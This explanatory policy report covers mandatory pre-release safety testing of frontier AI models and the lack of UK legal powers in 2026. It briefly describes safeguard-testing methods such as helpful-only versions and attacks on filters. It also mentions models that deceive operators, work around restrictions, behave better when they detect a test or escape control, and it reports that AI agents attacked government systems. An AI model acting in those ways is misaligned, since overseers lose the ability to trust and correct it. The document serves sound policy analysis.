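# Pre-release safety assessment of frontier AI models: should it be mandatory, and what did the UK lack?

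## What is a pre-release safety assessment, and what could "mandatory" mean?

A pre-release safety assessment is the testing and review of a new AI model before its developer makes it available to anyone outside the company. The assessors try to find out whether the model can do things that might cause serious harm, how easily its protections against misuse fail, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. Leading developers assess their own models and often let outsiders test them too. In the UK, the main outside tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and works by agreement with the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said AISI had tested over 30 models.

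People who call for mandatory assessments may want anything from a duty to publish a policy document to a ban on launching a model without a licence.

### Which models, and what counts as release

The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A statute needs a more precise definition, and lawmakers have tried different ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses computing power. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This measure is useful because a developer can work out the number before training starts. But the threshold no longer tracks the frontier very well, and a model can be among the most capable in the world without meeting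 California's definition. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model with its rivals, and counts it as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability test. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of classified benchmarks of skill in cyber attack and defence. Both approaches keep up with the technology better than a fixed number does,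 but they require a fair amount of testing just to find out whether the rule applies to a model.

Release means making the model available outside the company that built it. A developer can put the model in a consumer app, sell access through a paid interface on which other firms build products, or offer it first to a few chosen partners. In each case the model normally stays on computers that the developer or its contractors control, so the developer can still tighten a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Withdrawal prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done. A developer that releases an open-weight model loses this control, because anyone can download the model's parameters, copy them and retrain the model to drop its refusals. For an open-weight model, the assessment before release is therefore the last one that can change the developer's decision.

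A mandatory rule would also need to define "release" carefully. California's act treats giving a model to a third party for use as deployment, but exempts access whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Giving fifty banks early access therefore counts as deployment, but sending the model to AISI for testing does not. Internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company, is not release and may begin months earlier. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal deployment too, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

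### The steps of an assessment

Someone first has to decide which harms to look for. AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas: help for malicious users in fields such as cyber crime, chemistry and biology; wider harms to society; weak safeguards; and loss of control, where a model might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene. California's legislators counted only a short list of dangers, such as weapons assistance and escape from the developer's control, and only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That list leaves out chatbots that foster addiction or make self-harm easier, both of which Brundage and colleagues include.

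Capability evaluation, which comes next, tests what the model can do when pushed. The ordinary product is unsuitable for this because it may refuse a request for help with a pathogen, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have helped. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around this. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It can let testers fine-tune the model on their own data, which sometimes brings out abilities that prompting misses. It can also show them the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, so that they get steadier estimates from fewer trials.

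In safeguard testing, by contrast, assessors take the product as users will meet it, with refusals and filters on, and try to get past those protections. They may attack the whole system or probe a single filter. The results only make sense alongside those from capability testing, because a weak filter matters little on a model with no dangerous capabilities.

Assessors also study how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it deceives its operators or works around a restriction to finish a task. Reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, helps with this. Tests have several limits, one of which is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

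Someone then writes an overall conclusion, usually by comparing the results with a risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk above which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. This takes judgement, and outsiders may disagree with the developer's. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a section on AI that automates AI research. Evaluators from the nonprofit METR assessed that section in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

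Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, fix it and test it again, or withhold it. It can also compromise, for instance by selling access through an interface without releasing the weights.

### Who does the work, and what they need to see

A developer can carry out every step itself and has the fullest access, but it also has the strongest commercial interest in a reassuring answer, which is the main reason for bringing in someone else. Independent assessors can repeat the tests and challenge the written judgement if the developer shows them enough. How much they see has varied a lot, even at one company within one autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it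 redacted nothing. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the same month as the review.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. In the same paper, it said that AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

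Charnock and colleagues sort outside assessors' access to a model into three levels. At the lowest, assessors send prompts and read the answers but learn little about how the developer built the model, which may be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial background information, and suits a model with a significant jump in capability. At the highest, assessors can inspect and alter the internals and read the developer's full test reports. The paper suggests this level for step-changes in capability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result, so a government that wanted to make release conditional on a test would need the deepest access. With that access, a careless or malicious assessor could leak the model or ways to defeat its filters. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers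 or by having the assessors work on site.

Even with the deepest access available today, outsiders must rely partly on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Six obligations

"Mandatory" can refer to any of six different duties, which can be roughly ranked by how far each takes the release decision away from the developer.

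| Rung | What the law demands | What a developer breaks by releasing an untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Publish a safety policy | Nothing, unless the policy promises tests and the law makes the developer keep its promise |
| Testing duty | Assess the model before release | The duty itself |
| Submission duty | Send the evidence to an authority | The duty, if the law lists the evidence required; otherwise the developer may have nothing to send |
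| Access duty | Let a government body or independent assessor test the model | The duty, if the developer kept the assessor out |
| Notice-and-wait duty | Tell an authority, then wait for a fixed period | Nothing, once the period is over |
| Approval requirement | Obtain an authority's consent | The ban on release without consent |

As the right-hand column shows, a higher rung does not include the requirements of the rungs below it. A developer could notify the authority, wait for the required period and lawfully release a model that nobody had tested. A legislature that wants both testing and a waiting period has to write both into the law.

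The publication duty is the most common in American state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must comply with its own published framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day of release, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it released an untested model, its most likely offence would be breaking its own framework.

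A legal duty to test closes that gap only if the law also sets a standard for the tests. Without one, a developer could comply by running a public benchmark in an afternoon.

Under a submission duty, officials learn what the developer found, though how useful this is depends on how much the developer sends. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Officials can ask questions about a summary but cannot check it against the model.

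The access duty lets someone check, and Illinois enacted a version of it in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers there must undergo yearly audits, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must get all necessary materials, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own published standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The yearly audits also aren't tied to launches, so a company could release a model between audits.

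Evaluators also need enough time with the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

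The American executive order contains a voluntary version of the notice-and-wait duty, so a company that declines breaks no law. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days.

The same order expressly denies any authority for an approval requirement, whether through mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An approval requirement differs from a notice-and-wait rule when the authority does nothing, because only the notice-and-wait rule lets the developer release the model once the waiting period ends. Approval also requires an authority willing to grant it. AISI has so far declined that role, and insisted in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government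 safety certificates".

### One worrying result under each rule

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron. With its refusals removed, Heron can break into a simulated water company's control system with no human help. The filters meant to prevent this fail after two days of attack. The company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards at this level of capability, but a rival is about to launch, and the sales team wants Heron on the paid interface next week.

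If the company has only a publication duty, the one obstacle to the launch is its own policy. If the law requires it to follow that policy, it must strengthen the filters or rewrite the policy. California allows 30 days to publish a rewritten policy with a justification, so the public might not see the reasons until after the launch. Under a testing duty, the company has already complied, and Heron can go on sale next week. Under a submission duty, the company would have to send the results to an official, who could call the company or warn the water industry but could not delay the launch.

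Under an access duty, a second team would also test the model. It might break the filters in an afternoon, or it might find that the simulated plant was far easier to attack than any real one and that the first team overstated the danger. Either way, the company would learn more and would still be free to launch.

A 30-day notice-and-wait duty gives people time to respond. Water companies could patch their systems, the developer's engineers could repair the filters, and ministers could use any other powers they had. If nobody acted, Heron would go on sale on day 31 with the fault still in it.

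Only an approval requirement keeps Heron off the market until someone outside the company agrees to its release. The authority might refuse, or it might approve the release on condition that a fresh team fails to break the new filters. It might also be slow. If the alarm was false, water companies that could have used Heron to find their own weak points would go without it for no benefit.

Now suppose the company plans to publish Heron's weights. The download would not include the filters that run on the company's servers, and after day 31 the company could neither repair the model nor recall it. Every rung below approval would let the company decide whether to take that irreversible step. On all six rungs, as long as the duty is tied to release, the company's own staff could be using Heron throughout.

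## Did any UK law stop the release of an unassessed model?

As of 6 December 2026, no general UK law stopped a company from offering a frontier model to the British public without testing it, telling the government about it or waiting for anyone's agreement. None of the six duties described above applied to frontier models as a class. The government showed no sign of wanting to impose one by itself. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing before public release and defended the existing system, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field.

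A few UK statutes require a company to assess one kind of harm before it launches a service, and others let a regulator act afterwards. The UK also licenses certain uses of AI in advance. None of these laws was written with general-purpose models in mind.

### AISI works without legal powers

AISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or impose a penalty. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. If a developer declines to hand over a model, AISI can only ask again. If AISI receives a model and finds something dangerous, it can suggest a fix, but the developer can ignore it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie argues that AISI's purpose is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them, and that people who say it already does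 the job of a model regulator misread that purpose.

AISI can still test a model after release, as any paying customer could. But it would not have the "helpful-only" version needed for capability evaluation, and the public would already be using the model while AISI tested it for dangers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister Narayan (2026) wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. Yet the government relied on those companies for the access its own assessments required. On the same day, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No British minister or regulator had the power to turn this request into an order.

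### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The fullest official account of what is missing came from a committee of MPs on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and identified ten gaps:

1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models.
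3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over internal deployment, training and containment.
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

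Four of these bear directly on whether an unassessed model can reach the public.

The committee called AISI's work invaluable and credited the companies' voluntary cooperation with making it possible. It did not accuse the companies of refusing to cooperate, but it complained that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing. A developer that wants to beat a rival to market can legally cut AISI's access from, say, three weeks to three days, or give it no access to a model at all. A statute to close this gap would have to specify the level of access, or a developer could comply by sending AISI a login to the public product.

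A developer's case for releasing a model usually rests partly on claims that an outsider cannot check just by prompting the model, such as that its filters catch most attacks, that the company monitors its own agents or that its staff followed the safety policy. UK consumer law forbids companies to mislead their customers, but it does not provide for laboratory inspections. METR's evaluators could challenge Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had chosen to show them unpublished data. A British official could not have compelled Anthropic to share the same data.

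The law as it stood did not require a developer to show anybody that a model was acceptably safe before releasing it. An authority that wanted to intervene would have had to find a breach of some existing law, probably after the harm had begun. A duty to produce evidence before release would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does for a new medicine. That evidence would have to meet some standard, and the lack of one is the first gap on the committee's list. The committee thought that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept. No government had yet made those decisions for frontier models.

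AISI had no **power to stop a release**. Even if it had full access to a model, verified the developer's claims and concluded that the safeguards were too weak, a developer that disagreed could still release the model. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. This gap does more than the other three to explain why assessed and unassessed models had the same legal status in the UK. Filling it alone would be risky, because an official who could stop a release but had no right to see the model would have to rely on the company's own report.

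The committee made recommendations on every gap, but a select committee cannot change the law. Twelve days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up part of its argument under questioning from its chair, Liam Byrne. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham sets out four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and they placed no duty on any developer. They are also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's remarks the following week, unless the government expects the checking to remain voluntary or to come from an international agreement.

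### Laws written for other purposes

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider body of law that might apply to AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators but none to coordinate them. The committee also complained that developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a fault. Still, some of these laws have real force, and one comes close to requiring an assessment before release.

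The UK's data protection law, its version of the General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people before they start. If an organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead, and the regulator normally has eight weeks to respond. The law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, and it has delayed some launches.

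In 2023, Snap added a chatbot called My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app, Snapchat. That October, months after the launch, the data protection regulator warned in a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children, and that it might order Snap to stop offering the chatbot. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The law required an assessment before release, but the regulator enforced it only after millions of people had the product. The assessment also concerned privacy, so a model could pass it and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

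The Online Safety Act 2023 has larger penalties but a narrower reach, applying mainly to search engines and to services on which users can encounter each other's content. It can cover a chatbot if the chatbot searches the web or if users share its output on the same service. A new service has three months from its start to assess the risk of illegal content, but an existing service must make a fresh assessment before any significant change to its design or operation. A social network may therefore have to assess the risk before adding a powerful new model to its site. However, the network does the assessment itself and does not need Ofcom, the regulator, to agree with the result.

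The limits of the act became obvious in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images circulated, but said the following month that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the act treats chatbots. Ministers promised to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. Even if those duties covered every provider, they would leave out much of what assessors of frontier models look for. A model that can break into a water company's control system is dangerous because of what it does, which a rule about illegal content barely covers.

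Product safety law bans unsafe consumer products from the market, and authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall them. However, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 were designed for goods, so they cover a talking doll with a language model inside, but probably not the same model on a website. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gave ministers broad powers to modernise product rules, also focuses mainly on tangible items.

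One provision does deal directly with testing AI models. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK, even with a computer, so a tester who checked whether a model could produce one would risk committing the offence if it did. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out these tests under set conditions. As drafted, the amendment permits testing but does not require it. A developer can leave its model untested, and an authorised charity cannot make the developer hand it over.

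The same bill contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images. This bans the release of one kind of model, even before the model has harmed anyone. But the offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for, so it does not cover the developer of a general-purpose image model that turns out to be capable of generating such images.

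### Where the UK does require permission first

British law already requires companies to get approval before they can deploy some machines with a known purpose. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on British roads only if the government has authorised it. The vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" by being able to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the government can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In 2025, ministers said they expected the full regime to begin in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

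Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease. The manufacturer of a low-risk device can generally declare for itself that the device meets the rules. For higher-risk devices, an independent organisation approved by the regulator must examine the evidence before the device goes on sale. This is an approval requirement in the sense used here, although the approval comes from a specialist body rather than a minister.

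A general-purpose model falls outside both regimes because each applies only to particular uses. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. If another company builds a diagnostic tool on the model, that company, not the original developer, becomes the manufacturer and has to produce the evidence.

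A practical reason to regulate AI at the point of use is that a system is easier to assess when it has a specific task. Assessors can compare a self-driving car with a competent driver or count the tumours a cancer detector misses, but a model that writes poems, code and legal letters has no single task on which to pass or fail. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments for AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan relied on this reasoning, answering that AI has so many applications that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

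The argument works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool but badly for the capabilities the MP had asked about. No company markets a model for attacking water plants or designing pathogens, and people who misuse a model in these ways will not apply for authorisation, so a regulator that reviews intended uses will never see these uses in an application.

### The AI-agent clause in the cyber bill

In October 2026 the government moved towards a power over AI models through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill's main purpose is to update the security rules for organisations that keep the country running, such as energy suppliers, hospitals and water companies, and to extend those rules to data centres and firms that manage other companies' computer systems. These organisations must take proportionate steps to secure their systems and must report serious incidents.

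On 12 October the government said it would explore changes to the bill to protect essential services from AI, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It tabled a new clause on AI agents on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

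Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* on the website UnHerd, gave a much more dramatic account of the clause. In Smith's reading, it lets the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith also objected that Parliament would have about one day to scrutinise the clause.

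The two accounts can be reconciled. Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer through the category of "critical supplier". This is plausible, so it would be wrong to say that the clause can affect only the operators of essential services. But the bill would cover the developer because of whom it supplies, so releasing a frontier model to the public would not be enough.

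As the government introduced it in November 2025, the bill also restricts who can be a critical supplier. A regulator has to designate the supplier, which must serve a regulated organisation directly and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of causing disruption with a significant impact on the economy or society. An American company that runs a model on its own servers for the electricity grid could meet that test. Smith extends the point to open-weight models, where it is weaker. If a grid operator downloads a model from a public website and runs it on its own machines, the developer may have no continuing role in the supply. Regulations under the new clause could draw the boundary differently, which is a fair reason for Parliament to examine them closely.

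Even on Smith's reading, the powers amount to access and testing duties for some developers. Smith does not describe a rule requiring an authority's consent before a model is released. The clause was also not yet law on 6 December. The bill began in the Commons, so MPs have to agree to the Lords' additions before it can become law. The clause's practical effect then depends on the consultation and the regulations, and no developer has a duty under it to test anything until ministers make those regulations.

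### An untested American model, on sale tomorrow

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, belongs to a company in California, and this time nobody has tested it. The company plans to release it to British customers tomorrow through a website and a paid interface. Heron can break into a water company's control system.

| Law or body | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
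| AISI | Can ask for the model, and the company may refuse | Can test the public version, advise the company and warn others |
| Data protection | The company must assess any likely high risk to people's privacy, and consult the regulator if it cannot reduce it | The regulator can order the company to stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
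| Online Safety Act | Nothing, if Heron is a new service | If the act covers Heron, the company has three months to assess illegal content. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue for breaches, and ask a court to restrict access |
| Product safety | Nothing, unless Heron comes inside a physical product | Authorities can recall the physical product |
| Child abuse image laws | The company may seek authorisation to test, but need not | Police can prosecute users who make illegal images |
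| Vehicle and device rules | Nothing, because the company claims no driving or medical use | Regulators can act if a company sells Heron for such a use without authorisation |
| AI-agent clause | Nothing | Nothing yet. Later, perhaps a duty to test or give access, if Heron supplies an essential service |

The only binding requirement in the middle column is a privacy assessment, which would not reveal that Heron can break into water plants. If the company has done that assessment properly, it can legally release Heron immediately.

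Suppose AISI signs up as a customer and discovers the problem in the first week. It can call the company, which may well respond, since a public warning from AISI would be embarrassing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, can tell water companies what to look out for. If the company refuses to act, officials have no obvious law to use against it. The data protection regulator could order it to stop only for reasons related to personal data, and Ofcom would first have to show that the Online Safety Act applied.

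Ministers do have one very broad emergency power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. In theory, they could use these to make British internet providers block Heron. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government used this power even during the Covid pandemic, and one laboratory result from AISI might not persuade a court that the conditions had been met.

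If a British user then attacks a real water company with Heron, the police can prosecute the user under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The water company could try to sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, and the claim could take years.

Restricting Heron in Britain would be even harder if the company published its weights. An order against the company would not delete the copies people had already downloaded, and blocking its website would not stop someone in Britain from running a copy at home. The data protection and online safety regulators could pursue, one at a time, British businesses that offered services built on Heron, but only for those businesses' own breaches.

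## Why did the UK rely on voluntary agreements?

British governments chose to keep AISI's testing voluntary, but their reasons changed. In 2023 the Conservatives said it was too early to legislate. Labour promised a law in 2024 and then put it off. By July 2026 a Labour minister was telling MPs that the voluntary system had given Britain access to models that, as far as the minister knew, no country outside the United States had obtained through legislation.

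### Too early for a law

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new regulator or law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, at first without any legal duty to do so. The government argued that rigid rules would hold back innovation and soon go out of date. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and the government said it was too early to regulate the kind of model behind it.

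Under this plan, no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models themselves. Sunak responded by building a body to study them, which became AISI. In a speech in October 2023, he said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would learn to test models before deciding about legislation.

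### What the companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park the following week. On its second day, 2 November, nine companies agreed that governments should test the companies' next generation of models before and after deployment. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Ten countries and the EU also joined the agreement: the UK, the US, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk a day earlier but did not join the testing agreement.

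The Bletchley deal was a statement of intent. It did not say how long before launch a company should hand over a model, how much access the testers should have, or what should happen if they found something alarming. Skipping the tests would break a company's promise but would not be illegal. The deal also left each government free to develop its own regulation, so it did not prevent Britain from legislating the next year.

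Voluntary agreements were faster than legislation. A bill would have taken months to pass, and AISI did not yet have the staff to use any powers it gained. In February 2024, the Conservative government said that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once the risks were better understood. It added that binding rules introduced too soon might miss the real dangers or stifle innovation.

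The second set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* recounts that sixteen companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The Seoul text went further than Bletchley on release decisions. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

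In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to withhold dangerous models, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. They agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which left them free to decide when that was. A company could therefore honour the commitments without ever sending a model to AISI.

### Labour promises binding rules

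Labour criticised the voluntary approach while in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary agreement with a statutory code and make companies share their test results. He argued that politicians had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. In its election manifesto that June, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

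Labour won the election, and the King's Speech of July 2024 set out its plans for the parliamentary session. The new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November, Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would follow within a year. He said it would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Kyle was proposing an access duty without an approval requirement.

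Three events in February 2025 suggested that the government was moving away from mandatory rules. The UK joined the US in refusing to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Then *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill to align with the new Trump administration.

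Rachovitsa reads the first two events as a turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities, and points to new wording in AISI's public material, where "societal impacts" became "societal resilience". The US renamed its own institute that June. Rachovitsa's claim that both institutes now deal only with security risks goes too far if security means protection from malicious outsiders. AISI still studied whether models might escape human control, as ministers told Parliament in 2026. The change of name did not reduce AISI's powers, because it had none. But it made a wide-ranging safety law look less likely, since the government had just narrowed the list of harms its own experts would study.

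In June 2025, *The Guardian* reported a second delay, of at least a year, this time because ministers wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. That tied a fairly narrow proposal about testing to a bitter dispute over whether AI companies may train models on books, music and pictures without the owners' permission. The dispute was still unresolved a year later. In July 2026, a government minister in the Lords acknowledged that the government's earlier copyright proposals had failed to win over the creative industry, the technology industry or the Lords.

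In October 2025, an MP asked the government to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the risk to the public. Narayan, a minister, described the voluntary system in reply but gave no assessment. In February 2026, Narayan wrote that the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed", but did not say what evidence would be enough.

A new parliamentary session opened in 2026, again without a frontier AI bill. On 20 May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked Narayan whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). She pointed out that even Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted mandatory vetting of models before release. When a peer asked in July when AI regulation would arrive, the Lords minister said that the government would legislate "where we need to" and mentioned a bill to make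 regulators do more for economic growth.

According to a *Guardian* report of 18 September 2026, ministers under Keir Starmer, Labour's prime minister until that July, had worked on compulsory testing before launch, but the work lapsed. No such bill reached Parliament. The report suggests that Labour had not forgotten its manifesto, and that ministers thought a legal duty worth developing even while they defended the voluntary system in public.

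### Narayan's evidence in July 2026

Narayan gave the fullest official defence of that system on 8 July 2026, in the last days of Starmer's government, before what was then the Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no statutory authority to obtain models before release.

In the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan treated legislation as a means of making Britain about the best place in the world to check models before deployment. Narayan said that, outside the US, only Britain had early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AISI had evaluated all of those companies' recent core models. AISI had obtained this access through "state capacity", meaning that the companies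 cooperated because its staff were good enough to be useful to them, and any new mechanism would have to work better than this arrangement.

Narayan was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for testing at some point, but did not promise one. Maynard then told the minister that Britain could not stop a model from being released. Narayan agreed, and said that Britain could not stop highly capable Chinese models that anyone could download either, so it should put more effort into becoming resilient.

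The argument about access is serious, because AISI had built something that other governments lacked and a badly drafted law might damage it. But Narayan also called Britain's ability to get hold of models "very tenuous", which is as much a reason to put it into law as to leave it alone. The point about Chinese models is a weaker defence of having no power over American ones, because a rule that covered only the companies already working with AISI would still cover many of the most capable models in the world.

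### Burnham abolishes the department

Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. The department had been responsible for the promised bill. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy and AISI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, would lead overall strategy from the centre of government. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and emerging industries went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds.

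On one view, this raised the status of AI policy, since AISI now sat close to the prime minister and Narayan gained the right to attend Cabinet. But Ball (2026) warned in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham might have divided responsibility for AI policy so widely that nobody could manage it. One digital policy consultant told Ball that they had given up on getting any work done before September or October, while officials worked out whom they now worked for.

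By then the political pressure had grown. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and several reports that AI agents built by American companies had attacked government systems in Australia, the US and Canada. In September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee, wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

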